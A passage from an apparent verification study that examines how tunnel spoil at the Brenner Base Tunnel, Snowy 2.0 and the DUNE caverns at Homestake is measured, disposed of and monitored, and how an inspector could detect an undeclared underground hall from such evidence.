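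The Austrian sites together hold 11 million cubic metres, a million less than the amount of spoil that supposedly had to go there. All the sites together hold 15.75 million, although Orsi, Rapp and Burger expected them to take about 17 million. Euronews' *What it takes to build the world's longest railway tunnel* (2026) gives a total of 21.5 million cubic metres of spoil for the whole project, some of which is for concrete.

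None of these publications specifies whether the 21.5 million is a bank, loose or placed volume. The disposal sites can hold 73 per cent of the rock if the figure is a placed volume, 56 per cent if it is a bank volume (at a placed-to-bank ratio of 1.3), and 96 per cent if it is a loose volume (with a swell factor of 1.7). All three shares are far above the 24 per cent that went to disposal sites at the Gotthard.

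The tunnel's dimensions could show whether the 21.5 million cubic metres is a bank, placed or loose volume. EU Construction Platform's *Brenner Base Tunnel reaches construction milestone* (2026) gives a planned network of 230 km, including all tubes and galleries. The average cross-section would then be 93 square metres for a bank volume, 72 for a placed volume and 55 for a loose one. An inspector could compare these figures with surveyed cross-sections.

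### Moving the stream first

The Padaster valley joins the Wipp valley from the east, near the town of Steinach am Brenner. Before the work began, its lower part had a partly grassed floor 100 to 150 m wide. Further up, the valley narrowed to a wooded V and then to a gorge a few tens of metres across. A stream, the Padasterbach, ran down the middle towards Siegreith, a district of Steinach just below the valley mouth. Tipping rock into such a valley without moving the stream creates a dam of loose stone, which the water will pond behind or cut through.

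In BBT SE's account, the first job was therefore to build a 1,500 m diversion tunnel to carry the stream past the dump. Builders dug one section as a trench in the valley floor, roofed it over and later buried that section under the fill. Upstream they built a large barrier to catch boulders and trees during floods, and about 100 m below the barrier an intake that directs the stream into the tunnel. A severe storm struck Siegreith in July 2012, just after the barrier was finished, and BBT SE credits the barrier with helping to protect the district.

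Two more tunnels connected the valley to the works. One, 700 m long, lets vehicles reach the dump without driving past houses. The other, 950 m long according to BBT SE's brochure, carries conveyors straight from the excavation to the dump. Together with the stream diversion, 3,150 m of tunnel was built solely to prepare a place for the spoil. An observer could have seen the portals, flood barriers and diverted stream before most of the rock arrived, as with the silos and sidings at the Gotthard.

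The ground under the fill also needed work. Geologists drilled 18 boreholes and measured 3.8 km of seismic profiles, which use the speed of vibrations through the ground to indicate how compact it is. They found 20 to 60 m of loose sediment above the bedrock. Most of it was gravel, which can bear a heavy load, but it contained layers of softer silt and clay. Orsi and colleagues concluded that builders would have to replace the silt and clay where they lay at or near the surface.

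### A hundred and thirty layers

The finished fill will be about 1.4 km long and up to 78 m deep, and will cover 22.5 hectares. Published volumes range from 7.5 million cubic metres in BBT SE's *Padastertal circular hiking trail*, a visitor leaflet, to "nearly 8 million" in the geological study. A volume of 7.7 million cubic metres gives a mean depth of 34 m. At that depth, the fill from the example cavern would cover less than 4 hectares. In a simple V-shaped valley, the upper half of the depth holds three quarters of the rock, so the surface rises more and more slowly as the valley fills.

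Workers spread the rock in layers 60 cm thick and compact each one before adding the next, so the deepest point needs at least 130 layers. Sensors on the roller measure the stiffness of the ground. Technicians also drop weights onto a steel plate to test how much the surface gives, and dig small pits to measure the density. The permit requires tests of the rock's resistance to sliding before filling starts and whenever the material changes, because a steep slope of weaker rock might fail.

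Density tests at the Padaster valley and Ahrental gave 2.0 to 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, so 7.7 million cubic metres of fill would weigh between 15.4 and 20.8 million tonnes. If the solid rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, the excavated volume was between 5.7 and 7.7 million bank cubic metres. The top of that range would require a fill with no voids, so the highest readings probably come from damp or unusually dense spots. The average density, which the builder's test records should supply, would narrow the range considerably.

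A survey of the surface could not reveal one extra hall. A hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres would produce about 65,000 cubic metres of fill, enough to raise the whole surface by 29 cm. Settlement could easily hide that rise, since the deepest part of the fill would drop 39 cm if it sank by only half a per cent of its height. The permit requires the builder to calculate the expected settlement and make the surface higher to compensate, so the design height includes an allowance that an inspector would also have to check. BBT SE's figures of 7.5 and 7.7 million cubic metres differ by 200,000 cubic metres, about as much fill as three such halls would produce.

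### Keeping water out of the fill

Water is the main danger once the rock is in place, since it can wash out fine grains, weaken slopes and build up pressure. The permit, which an appeal tribunal amended in 2010, forbids the builder to dispose of rainwater by letting it soak into the fill. Rainwater has to run off the surface into a settling basin, where mud sinks to the bottom, and then into the stream.

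The stream will return to a new bed on top of the fill. The permit requires a sealing layer 1.5 m thick under the bed. Engineers may make this layer from processed spoil if it passes the tests. At the highest permeability allowed, about 9 mm of water a day could soak through. Above the seal, builders set large boulders tightly together and wedge smaller stones into the gaps to keep floods from tearing up the bed.

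The buried diversion tunnel has to bear the weight of 78 m of fill, between 156 and 211 tonnes on each square metre. Some of the tunnel rests on bedrock and some on softer ground, so it could bend or crack where the two meet. The permit therefore requires sealed joints, drains along both sides, and pressure sensors in at least two cross-sections to compare the real load with the calculated one. It also requires protection against the acidic water that the pyrite may produce.

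Sixteen wells monitor the groundwater. The deepest reaches 68 m and enters the bedrock, while others end in the gravel or above the thin layers of silt. Technicians track the water level because the weight of the fill could squeeze the pores in the old sediment and push the water up. They also measure temperature and electrical conductivity, which help distinguish between bodies of groundwater. A change in conductivity could show that water from the fill was reaching the gravel below, although the natural schist around the valley would make the chemistry harder to interpret.

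Surveyors check the slopes by measuring the positions of fixed points, adding new ones as the fill rises. Monitoring must continue for five years after completion, and a report must then be written proposing what should follow. For as long as the fill exists, someone must inspect the flood barriers every year after the snow melts and again in September, and clear fallen timber from the stream.

All this work produces many documents. In 2014 the province checked the ground prepared for one phase of filling before any rock was placed there. Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung's *Deponie „Padastertal“* (2014) quotes opinions from eleven bodies and specialists, on subjects from dust to snow slides. A secretive state could skip the public procedure, but it would still have to make most of the measurements.

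### Filling by conveyor

Sebastian Reimann, a project manager at the tunnel, told Euronews that the site received more than 250,000 cubic metres a month while four boring machines were running. At that rate, the valley would have been full in 31 months. The work took much longer. The first phase passed its inspection in 2012, and the conveyors were still running in 2026. Once the fill had spread to its full area, a month at the peak rate would have raised it by 1.1 m, which satellite height measurements might detect.

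The conveyors reached a maximum length of 30 km. Moving the peak volume of 250,000 cubic metres a month in 27-tonne lorries would take roughly 490 to 830 loads a day, depending on whether the volume is measured loose or placed. This is far more than the 100 lorries a day, driving through the village for several years, that Euronews contrasts with the conveyors. At 100 loads a day, delivering the fill would take more than 15 years, even using the lowest estimate of its total weight.

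Conveyors can also take spoil from the machine to the dump without it crossing a public road or changing hands, so outsiders don't keep records of it as they did at the Gotthard. An inspector would have to rely on surveys of the fill and on the builder's belt scales, if there are any. But the rock stays in one place, where an inspector can measure it again.

Most of the work in the valley was visible. The conveyor belts ran inside covers that formed a shining tube along the valley, and four towers dropped rock on to the fill, where machines spread and rolled it. In 2014, officials supported temporarily keeping a stand of trees to reduce dust at Siegreith. Such trees could also have blocked part of the view from below, but not the view from above or from the public footpath around the site. BBT SE's notice *Padastertal* (May 2026) invited walkers to watch the conveyors from a new viewing platform.

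By the summer of 2026 the valley was, in the words of one of Reimann's colleagues, a grey stony desert, and workers were building the new stream bed across it. On 28 July crews made the final breakthrough between the Austrian and Italian main tubes. By then, crews had dug about 220 km of the 230 km network. Those on the Austrian side of that breakthrough had used explosives, and the visitor leaflet lists their section among those that sent rock to the Padaster valley. The fill therefore probably contains both flat chips and blasted blocks, and an inspector who drilled into a pocket of blasted rock could not treat it as evidence of an undeclared cavern.

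### What grass and trees will cover

Restoration is due to begin in 2027. Workers will remove the conveyors, spread a thick layer of soil, and plant trees and shrubs. The plan combines mountain forest, pasture and land set aside for nature. Grazing on the new grass is banned for the first five years, and the builder must mow and fertilise it during that time. Reimann expects that in ten years "no one will believe there was once a huge construction site here".

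He may well be right about somebody walking through. Soil and plants will hide the bare grey rock, and the towers and belts will be gone. But the restored floor will be up to 80 m higher than the old one and much wider, which anyone can check against an earlier map. Without such a map, the valley's shape would be weaker evidence of filling, because glaciers also carve U-shaped valleys and the seismic profiles show that the bedrock beneath this one already has nearly that form.

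An inspector could also mistake the spoil for natural debris, because the tunnel's Bündner schist resembles the schist in the surrounding slopes. A borehole would be more useful, since the spoil consists of fresh, sharp-edged pieces in compacted layers, while the valley's natural stones are mostly rounded by water and lie in irregular beds. A new seismic profile along the old line should also show up to 78 m more loose material above the bedrock than the first survey did.

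The water works will remain on the surface. The stream will follow a sealed channel lined with boulders, and in its flatter upper part the permit specifies rows of stone set in concrete every 50 m. Tall trees may grow only outside the flood channel, so a strip of shrubs will mark its course through the new forest. The diversion tunnel will stay open as a flood spillway, with its intake above the fill and its outlet below. The tunnel would be better evidence of the fill than a debris barrier, which many Alpine streams have, because a tunnel carrying floodwater beneath a broad, level valley floor would be much harder to explain unless somebody had built that floor.

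## Snowy 2.0: reshaped heaps and rock placed in a reservoir

Snowy 2.0, a hydroelectric scheme in Australia, will pump water from Talbingo Reservoir up to Tantangara Reservoir when electricity is cheap and release it through turbines when demand is high. Snowy Hydro, the government-owned company behind it, plans about 27 km of concrete-lined water tunnels, another 20 km of supporting tunnels and an underground power station, all in Kosciuszko National Park. Whereas BBT SE set out to raise a whole valley floor at the Brenner, the builders of Snowy 2.0 have to fill valleys as little as possible and make their heaps of excavated rock look like natural hills.

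New South Wales approved the main works in May 2020 on conditions that include independent environmental audits, according to the NSW Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure's *Signed enforceable undertaking for Snowy Hydro Pty Limited* (2025). Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 Documents* lists five of those audits, along with half-yearly spoil reports and quarterly traffic reports. Outsiders can use these records to test how well a cooperative builder accounts for its rock.

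### Ten million cubic metres

In its August 2025 spoil plan, Snowy Hydro expects 9.9 million cubic metres of spoil, measured as placed volume. About 6.0 million will come from the Talbingo side, where the power station is, 3.4 million from Tantangara, and 0.5 million from Marica, a shaft site between the two. The builders intend to reuse 2.0 million within the project and must put nearly all of the rest in five permanent heaps.

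Snowy Hydro's *Spoil Report August 2024* (2025), which covers the six months to January 2025, uses a different measure of rock. Staff multiply the number of truck trips by the size of the truck to get a loose volume, so the last two columns of the table cannot be compared directly.

| Heap | Source of the rock | Planned, million m³ placed | Trucked there in six months, m³ loose |
|---|---|---|---|
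| Ravine Bay | Talbingo side | 2.5 | 466,381 |
| Lobs Hole | Talbingo side | 1.6 | 3,436 |
| GF01 | Talbingo side | 0.8 | 48,899 |
| Tantangara | Tantangara side | 2.7 | 179,326 |
| Rock Forest, outside the park | Marica | 0.3 | 0 |
| Temporary heap at Marica | Marica | – | 20,052 |

Both documents contain errors large enough to matter to an inspector. In the plan, the row for Marica lists 0.7 million cubic metres going to Rock Forest, which is more than Marica produces. The figure in the total row is 0.3 million, which fits the rest of the arithmetic, so the higher figure is evidently a misprint. It overstates the heap by 400,000 cubic metres, six times the fill from a hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres. The spoil report gives a six-month total of 754,416 cubic metres, but its table entries add up to 718,094. The difference is equivalent to 21,000 to 24,000 cubic metres of rock in the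 ground, almost half the volume of such a hall. Nothing suggests that Snowy Hydro is hiding anything, and an inspector should expect gaps like these in honest accounts.

The report also breaks down the rock by source. Boring machines produced 346,000 cubic metres, the two portals leading to the power station 261,000, and the intakes and shafts 111,000. The boring machines' figure is easy to check against their logs. The project's standard machines cut a bore about 11.6 m wide, so with a swell factor of 1.5 to 1.7, the Talbingo machinery must have advanced 1.2 to 1.4 km and the Tantangara machine 0.7 to 0.8 km. Rock from the power station can't be checked this way, because crews blast caverns in several stages and to irregular shapes. An extra hall would be easiest to conceal there, and an inspector would have to survey the caverns themselves.

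The total presents the same difficulty. If all 47 km of tunnel had the standard bore, it would yield 5.0 million bank cubic metres. The planned 9.9 million placed cubic metres would have occupied 6.9 to 9.0 million in the ground, depending on how tightly the rollers pack the rock. The remaining 1.9 to 4.0 million must come from caverns, shafts, intakes, roads and building sites, and the uncertainty in that remainder is 40 times the volume of the hidden hall.

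Trucks carry the spoil, mostly on roads inside the construction area. Over the six months they moved an average of 3,900 loose cubic metres a day, or 260 loads for a truck with a 15-cubic-metre body. To limit heavy traffic on public roads, the builders are keeping Marica's rock in a temporary heap and will take only the surplus to Rock Forest. Almost all the rock at Tantangara also went into a temporary heap at first. Trucks will have to move that rock again, so adding up every truck trip will count some rock twice.

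Published reports come out too late to catch a problem as it happens. Snowy Hydro lists a spoil report for the six months to January 2026 with a revision date of August 2026, seven months after the period ended. An inspector would need the truck logs to question a surplus while the rock was still in a separate stockpile.

### What counts as reuse

The plan is to reuse 2.0 million cubic metres of rock, a fifth of the spoil. Much of it will go back into the bored tunnels, where crews need a thick layer of fill to make a flat floor for vehicles. The rest will form permanent roads, rock armour against erosion and level ground at the portals. The national parks service may also take up to 40,000 cubic metres for its own roads.

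The builders reported reusing 43,580 cubic metres of rock in the six months to January 2025, or 6 per cent of what they trucked. Some of that was fill for the permanent heap at Tantangara, so reuse figures here, as at the Gotthard, can include rock that ends up in a deposit. The share may rise as crews finish tunnel floors and roads. If it stays at 6 per cent, the heaps will have to hold about 1.4 million cubic metres more than planned.

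Reusing spoil can hide a heap during construction, as at Lobs Hole. The spoil there first forms the level ground under workshops, plant and offices. Late in the project, crews will remove the buildings and reshape the fill into its final form. Until then, a satellite analyst would see an ordinary construction yard and might not realise that it was a large deposit of rock.

### Making a heap look like a hill

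Rock tipped from a truck settles at a slope of about 37 degrees, and a heap built that way usually has a flat top, straight edges and steep sides. Snowy Hydro plans to avoid all three. Its designers must keep slopes steeper than 18 degrees (a rise of 1 m for every 3 m across) to a minimum, avoid straight lines and engineered structures where they can, and shape each heap to suit the land around it.

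They use two design methods together. One copies the lengths, curves and gradients of natural slopes nearby. The other estimates how much soil rain would wash off a proposed slope, so that designers can flatten it before it erodes. Drainage density, the length of stream channel in a given area, also has to fit the surroundings. A smooth hill among hills cut by many small gullies would look wrong and would probably develop gullies of its own. The plan calls for natural-looking channels that join existing streams and contain few large rocks, unlike the boulder-lined stream bed in the Padaster valley, which would be much easier to recognise as artificial.

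Gentle slopes take up more land. If an early estimate of 7 million cubic metres on 55 hectares still holds, the mean depth is about 13 m. The sloping edge of a heap 13 m high is almost 40 m wide at 18 degrees, compared with 17 m at the angle at which tipped rock settles. Spreading the 7.9 million cubic metres now planned over the same 55 hectares would raise the mean depth to just over 14 m. That is less than half the mean depth of the Padaster fill, so the same volume of rock covers more than twice the area.

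The final step is to cover the rock with topsoil, or another material that holds enough water for plants, and establish native vegetation chosen for each site. If this succeeds, it will remove the bare grey rock, flat top and sharp outline that someone would use to recognise the heap in a single photograph. As in the Padaster valley, though, comparing the ground with a height map from before the project would still reveal the heap.

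Other evidence would survive under the soil. The debris on a natural slope comes mostly from the rock beneath it or just above it. The tunnels cut through several kinds of rock, including volcanic rock, gabbro and older sediments, and trucks bring material from different stretches to the same heap. If someone dug a pit or drilled a borehole and found sharp pieces of unrelated rocks packed together, erosion would be hard to accept as the explanation. Tracks on the surface may also be a clue, because the plan calls for vehicle access about every 200 m down the slope, for spraying weeds and fighting fires. Tracks that regular are unusual on a wild hillside, but forestry and fire services build them too.

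None of the heaps was finished by January 2025. Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 Annual Rehabilitation Report 2025 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring programme that includes quarterly observations and yearly drone surveys. The surveys should eventually show how quickly vegetation covers the heaps, which is the best available evidence on how long an inspector would have before the obvious signs disappeared.

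### Acid, asbestos and explosives

Water passing through a heap can carry traces of the rock out with it. Some of the rock at Snowy 2.0, like the Bündner schist at the Brenner, contains sulphides that form acid. The acid dissolves metals from the surrounding rock, and the acid drainage can harm streams long after digging stops.

Laboratory staff compare how much acid a sample could produce with how much its own minerals could neutralise. They also oxidise samples to see whether the rock turns acidic. A tonne of rock with 1 per cent sulphur, all of it in pyrite, can make about 31 kg of sulphuric acid, which takes 31 kg of pure limestone to neutralise. Snowy 2.0's builders accept treated rock only if its neutralising capacity is more than three times its acid potential.

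To reach that ratio, they mix the rock with lime or with other spoil that consumes acid. Where they have enough harmless rock, they also bury the treated material inside it to keep out air and water. During the exploratory stage, the plan was to compact limestone between layers of acid-forming rock, in amounts calculated from the acid potential of the layer above.

In the six months to January 2025 the builders identified 10,100 cubic metres of acid-forming rock, about 1.4 per cent of what they trucked. They blended it in nine batches. One batch passed narrowly, with a ratio of 3.2, and another reached 681. The ninth result was still pending when Snowy Hydro issued the report. Separate year-long tests indicated a very low risk of acid from the spoil as a whole.

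The treatment records also give the stretch of tunnel that each batch of rock came from, which an inspector could use to check that rock in a heap came from where the builder said it did. One entry gives 600 cubic metres of rock for a 6 m length of tunnel. A bore 11.6 m wide removes 634 cubic metres over that distance, so the entry is evidently a bank volume. Snowy Hydro thus publishes placed volumes in its plan, loose volumes in its truck counts and at least one bank volume in its treatment records.

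Limestone neutralises the sulphuric acid but forms calcium sulphate, some of which dissolves, so water leaving a treated heap can be salty without being acidic. It may also contain metals that stay dissolved in neutral water. The builders test for both the salt and the metals. But a natural outcrop of the same rock could produce similar water, so an inspector would need samples from upstream for comparison.

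Crews must handle rock containing natural asbestos differently, because no chemical treatment will make the fibres harmless. Geologists have confirmed asbestos along 5.6 km of the main water tunnel's route and consider it likely along another 2.4 km. Crews must put any rock that contains it in cells lined with clay or plastic sheeting, inside the Tantangara heap and above the reservoir's highest normal water level. They then cap each cell and lay a bright marker over it to warn anyone who digs there later. If all the rock from both stretches contained asbestos, the cells would have to hold about 1.1 million cubic metres, two fifths of the planned heap. The real amount is likely to be smaller, and crews found no asbestos in the six months to January 2025.

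A marked cell would clearly show that a deposit was engineered, but a secretive builder could leave out the marker or choose a site without asbestos. Explosives are harder to avoid, and blasting leaves nitrogen compounds on the broken rock, mainly ammonia, nitrate and nitrite. Rain washes these compounds into streams and groundwater.

That is probably what happened at Snowy 2.0. On 1 December 2023 the state's Environment Protection Authority issued a clean-up notice over suspected groundwater contamination downhill of the heaps on land. Samples taken near GF01 between February and June that year exceeded guideline values for ammonia, total nitrogen, and nitrate and nitrite combined. Total nitrogen was also too high at two other sites in October. Snowy Hydro's *Talbingo Rock Platform Management Plan* (2026) attributes the contamination to drilling and blasting.

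The notice stopped the builders from putting waste sludge and filter cake, the damp solids left by water treatment, in heaps inside the park. They began sending this waste to licensed landfills, and each load needed a waste classification. In the six months to January 2025, they took 5,442 cubic metres of soil, sludge and other waste off the site, about three quarters of it filter cake. They also pumped groundwater from several wells, added a unit to remove nitrate from water at Marica, and began placing rock at Tantangara on a lined base that collects leachate, water that has seeped through a heap.

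An inspector could take nitrogen in the water as a sign of blasting even after plants had covered the heap. This sign would be more convincing in a national park than on farmland, where fertiliser and livestock add the same compounds. Sewage from a workers' camp or explosives used in a quarry could also raise the readings. Snowy Hydro (2025) found slightly high levels of metals and nitrogen in groundwater near the heaps in January 2025, with the larger excesses downstream of GF01. But acidity and some other measures were outside their limits both upstream and downstream. The company put this down to seasonal conditions, so only the difference between the two sides of a heap is useful evidence.

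Sampling also depends on access. According to Snowy Hydro's *EPL 21266 Water Monitoring Results 2026 Jan to June* (2026), discharges in May 2026 met their limits, but staff took no samples that month from the three leachate basins at Ravine Bay because they could not reach them safely. Ravine Bay had received more rock than any other heap in the six months the spoil report covers. A state that wanted to keep an inspector away from the most informative water could give the same reason, and the inspector would struggle to disprove it.

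### Rock in Talbingo Reservoir

Early plans put part of the Ravine Bay heap under water. The present permit forbids placing rock cut by boring machines below either reservoir's full supply level (its highest normal water level) unless the state's planning secretary approves. In February 2026 the department approved a trial of 5,000 cubic metres in Talbingo Reservoir, and in May it accepted changes to the method.

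The trial was the first stage of building two temporary platforms, which need between 46,000 and 50,000 cubic metres of rock. Drilling rigs will stand on them while crews strengthen the sides of a channel leading to the water intake. Unlike Lake Uri's permanent islands, the Talbingo platforms are meant to stay for about a year, and the builders plan to do the underwater removal in 2027. The rock comes from the Ravine Bay heap, so anyone surveying Ravine Bay in the meantime would find less rock than was taken there from the tunnels.

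Before the rock goes into the reservoir, machines on land screen out most pieces smaller than 20 mm or larger than 400 mm, leaving a mixture of about 70 per cent blasted rock and 30 per cent rock cut by boring machines. Workers rinse the rock to remove nitrogen and collect the dirty water in a basin. Samples must then release less than 1.5 mg of nitrogen per litre in a leaching test. Trucks tip the approved rock near the shore, and excavators or bulldozers place it in the water.

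Bored rock carries less residue from explosives than blasted rock, but it contains more dust. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, mixed rock samples with reservoir water and varied the grain size, temperature and time. Aluminium was the only dissolved substance that consistently caused concern. Pieces larger than 2 mm released almost none, while grains smaller than about 0.2 mm released much more, and water at 21°C dissolved far more than water at 6°C.

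CSIRO then combined these results with a computer model of currents in Talbingo Reservoir. It predicted that the much larger Ravine Bay proposal, with about 1.4 million cubic metres of spoil, could raise aluminium above the guideline of 55 micrograms per litre close to the work, and that the aluminium would be more dilute further away. High concentrations of aluminium can poison fish, tadpoles and small invertebrates. The platforms need less than 4 per cent as much rock, and screening removes most of the grains that release aluminium, so their effect should be far smaller.

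Two silt curtains, sheets of fabric hanging from floating booms, surround the work and slow the spread of fine particles. Buoys on either side of the curtains measure turbidity (the cloudiness of the water) and send an alert if it passes a set limit. During the trial, staff also had to collect samples inside and outside the curtains twice a week and test them for dissolved aluminium, other metals and nitrogen. The reservoir is normally very clear, with a median turbidity of 1.1 to 1.4 units, so even a modest plume should stand out. Snowy Hydro lists a validation report on the trial, dated July 2026. The department had to approve this report before the builders could place the remaining rock.

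A plume is good evidence only if someone measures it while it lasts, and an inspector who arrived a year later would probably learn little from the water. Consultants working for the builders expected a minor, short-lived change in nitrogen near the platforms and a negligible change in the long term. They also thought the spoil was unlikely to cause algal blooms by itself, because a shortage of phosphorus usually limits the algae before a shortage of nitrogen does.

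The work itself is easier to see, because it requires trucks on the shore and booms on the water. At the planned rate of 500 to 1,200 cubic metres a day, the platforms take between six weeks and a little over three months to build. Rollers cannot compact rock on a lake bed, so a hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres would produce 75,000 to 85,000 cubic metres of loose rock. Tipping it at the same rate would take two to six months.

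Satellites can detect little of the rock once it is underwater, because their radar reflects off the surface and ordinary cameras show the bottom only where the water is clear and shallow. Talbingo's normal level varies by 8.8 m, from 534.4 to 543.2 m above sea level, so rock near the top of that range will sometimes emerge. Rock below 534.4 m will stay submerged unless the operator draws the reservoir down further than usual.

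A boat with an echo sounder could still measure the reservoir bed. The loose rock from the hidden hall would make a mound 5 m high over about 1.6 hectares, which a careful survey should find. If barges scattered the rock over a square kilometre, the layer would be only about 8 cm thick. That is probably too thin to detect by depth alone, so detecting it would require a core from the bed that showed fresh, sharp stone on top of older mud.

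Reservoirs have one advantage over natural lakes for this kind of search, because maps made before the valley was flooded may show where the bottom should be. But such maps can be wrong by several metres, and decades of natural sediment will have raised parts of the bed. A sonar survey made shortly before the suspected digging would be a much better baseline.

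## Large caverns and old mines: the Sanford laboratory and two underground data centres

Builders working near an old mine may be able to put excavated rock in the pit the miners left, instead of shaping a new hill or tipping the rock into a reservoir. If the miners also left halls, the builders may need to dig very little. The Sanford Underground Research Facility in South Dakota used an old mine for access and disposal. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter moved into halls that miners had already dug, while the Chinese technology company Tencent dug new ones into hills in Guizhou. All three sites consist of rooms instead of long tunnels, so they resemble a hidden data centre more closely than a railway does.

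### Three caverns under a gold mine

The Sanford laboratory occupies the former Homestake gold mine in the town of Lead. Its new caverns are for the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), which will study neutrinos, particles that pass through ordinary matter almost undisturbed. The experiment's detectors have to be about 1.5 km underground so that the rock above blocks cosmic radiation.

According to Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Largest neutrino experiment in the U.S. wins Project of the Year Award*, work began in early 2019 and ended in February 2024. Crews spent the first two years mainly restoring the old mine's equipment and started on the caverns in 2021. Slides from the Society of American Military Engineers (2023) list a $205 million contract for management and preparatory work and a $204 million contract for the excavation. The builders did not have to sink a new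 shaft, but preparing the mine cost about as much as digging the caverns.

Fermilab, the American physics laboratory that runs the project, gives the dimensions of all three caverns and a ventilation shaft in *Excavation of massive underground caverns for DUNE halfway complete*. The figures in the table are calculated as if the caverns were boxes, with an assumed rock density of 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre. In *The Sanford Underground Research Facility*, Heise (2017) gives the average density of the rock above the site as 2.76 to 2.82.

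| Part | Dimensions | Volume, m³ | Mass, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detector caverns | 152 × 20 × 27 m each | 166,000 | 464,000 |
| Equipment cavern | 190 × 20 × 11 m | 41,000 | 116,000 |
| Ventilation shaft | 3.7 m wide, 366 m high | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Total from dimensions | | 211,000 | 591,000 |
| Reported total, 800,000 US tons | | 259,000 | 726,000 |

The reported mass is 135,000 tonnes more than the dimensions account for, which happens to be the mass of rock from the example hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres. The true gap is somewhat larger, because the caverns have domed roofs and so hold less than boxes of the same dimensions. The tunnels connecting the caverns almost certainly explain the gap, since 2 km of tunnel 5 m wide and 5 m high would yield 50,000 cubic metres. An inspector would need the surveyed length of those tunnels to rule out a hidden hall.

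Reading the 800,000 US tons as metric tonnes would cause an error of similar size, adding more than 26,000 cubic metres to the excavation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *LBNF/DUNE Environmental Assessment* (2015) allowed for an excavation of up to 460,000 cubic yards, or 352,000 cubic metres. This is probably a loose volume rather than a bank volume. For a smaller group of caverns, the same assessment equates 153,000 cubic yards with 250,000 tons, or 1.9 tonnes per cubic metre, which is far too light for solid rock. An inspector who took the 352,000 cubic metres as a bank volume would expect 985,000 tonnes and conclude that some 260,000 were missing.

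### From the blast to the pit

Miners dug the caverns by drill and blast. They drove a small pilot tunnel along the top of each, widened it into a domed roof section, and then blasted downwards. According to Fermilab's *Excavation of huge caverns for DUNE particle detector is underway*, they secured the rock with about 16,000 bolts, each 6 m long.

The broken rock went up the Ross Shaft in large buckets called skips and through a crusher at the top. *Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) and Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE)* (2016), an early design report, notes that Homestake used to crush its rock to about 19 mm. If the restored crusher broke the rock to the same size, it destroyed the large angular blocks that would have been evidence of blasting.

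A 1.3 km conveyor then took the rock to the Open Cut, a disused surface mine. Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Crews install LBNF conveyor system above US-85* describes the route, which runs through an old ore tunnel, down a hill, over a highway and out past the edge of the pit. Homestake had a conveyor across the same highway from 1986 to 1998, and the designers of the new one copied some of its features. The old conveyor carried 12.37 million tons, so in an average year it moved more rock than DUNE produced in total.

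DUNE's conveyor carried rock into the pit, while Homestake's had carried ore out. Anyone who remembered the mine's conveyor might see nothing odd in the new one, but an inspector who noticed a belt filling the pit of a closed mine would have good reason to ask where the rock was coming from.

The conveyor started up in early summer 2021. If it ran from June 2021 to the end of January 2024, it carried an average of 740 tonnes a day, or about 1,040 tonnes per weekday. That is 39 loads for a 27-tonne truck, and roughly an eighth of the peak output of the boring machine at Göschenen. Crews had removed about 358,000 tonnes by January 2023, at around 600 tonnes a day, and they removed the remaining 367,000 at about 960 a day. The rate rose after they had finished the roof sections and begun blasting downwards.

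The capacity of the equipment would have been a poor guide to the size of the caverns. Kiewit, one of the contractors that built the conveyor, designed it to move up to 4,000 US tons (3,600 tonnes) in a ten-hour day, more than three times the weekday average. At full capacity, the conveyor could have moved the rock from the hidden hall in 37 extra days, provided the hoist and crusher could keep up.

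### One per cent of a very large hole

According to Fermilab's *LBNF excavation*, the rock fills less than 1 per cent of the Open Cut. One way to check this is to add up the material that miners removed. A marker recorded by the Historical Marker Database puts the total before 1945 at 48 million US tons. *Reserve calculations, mining, and milling of Homestake Mining’s Open Cut project described* describes a plan to remove more than 60 million tonnes in a later phase. Together, these amount to about 104 million tonnes, or 37 million cubic metres of solid rock.

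The pit's dimensions suggest a larger volume. The marker gives Homestake's projection for the year 2000 as 549 m wide, 1,372 m long and 293 m deep, and a cone with an oval mouth of that size holds 58 million cubic metres. A second marker in the Historical Marker Database gives the pit's width as about 800 m and its depth as 366 m, which raises the volume to 106 million cubic metres if the length is the same. DUNE's rock takes up 390,000 to 440,000 cubic metres when loose, or between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of the pit, so Fermilab's figure is believable. Even the example cavern of one million bank cubic metres would fill less than 5 per cent of the pit.

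Even so, if the rock were tipped in one place on level ground, it would form a cone about 60 m high and 160 m across, which would show up clearly in a comparison of height maps. The hidden hall would be much harder to find, because its rock would add less than 4 m to the cone's height.

Dust drew attention to the tipping while it was under way. Fermilab agreed in *Questions about dust* (2022) that the levels reaching the town were unacceptable. It had stopped tipping in December 2021 while it worked on a plan with the mayor. When tipping resumed, it was allowed only between 7 am and 5 pm and had to stop if dust reached the fence or the wind exceeded 24 km/h. The conveyor ran for only about 80 hours in the five weeks to 20 January 2022, but Fermilab reported that excavation was still on schedule, so an idle conveyor does not prove that digging has stopped.

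The controls did not always work. Fermilab later explained that on 30 March 2022 staff ran the conveyor in stronger wind and visible dust blew into a park. That October a helicopter sprayed a binding agent over the pile. Robbins (2023), in *Evaluation of Capping Methods at Homestake Open Cut Mine*, put the cost of each treatment at about $165,000, compared with more than $1.5 million for other ways of covering the rock. Robbins also noted that the state authority that runs the site might start tipping rock there again within five to ten years. If it does, fresh rock on the pile will have an ordinary explanation, and an inspector would need an earlier measurement of the pile for comparison.

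### Keeping the rock underground

A builder with access to an old mine could avoid the visible conveyor. *Reference Design Project Book*, an earlier plan for a laboratory at Homestake, included a detector cavern of 0.9 million cubic metres, almost as large as the example cavern. Its planners expected noise and dust from trucks to provoke public opposition. They proposed moving the rock from another shaft to the Open Cut on an underground conveyor, so that it would be visible only inside the pit. The conveyor would have been about 800 m long and cost about $5 million.

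For the smaller group of caverns, the U.S. Department of Energy considered leaving 250,000 tons of rock in existing underground spaces, as long as they were dry. Homestake has more than 600 km of tunnels and shafts, according to Heise. The hidden hall's 75,000 to 85,000 cubic metres of loose rock would fill 8 to 9.5 km of tunnel 3 m wide and 3 m high, less than 2 per cent of that length.

There would then be no new heap, no trucks and no dust outside. An inspector would have to compare the old workings, many of which may be flooded or unsafe, with the mine's maps. A tunnel packed with rock would not be conclusive, because miners often fill old workings to support the ground.

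### Lefdal: halls that already existed

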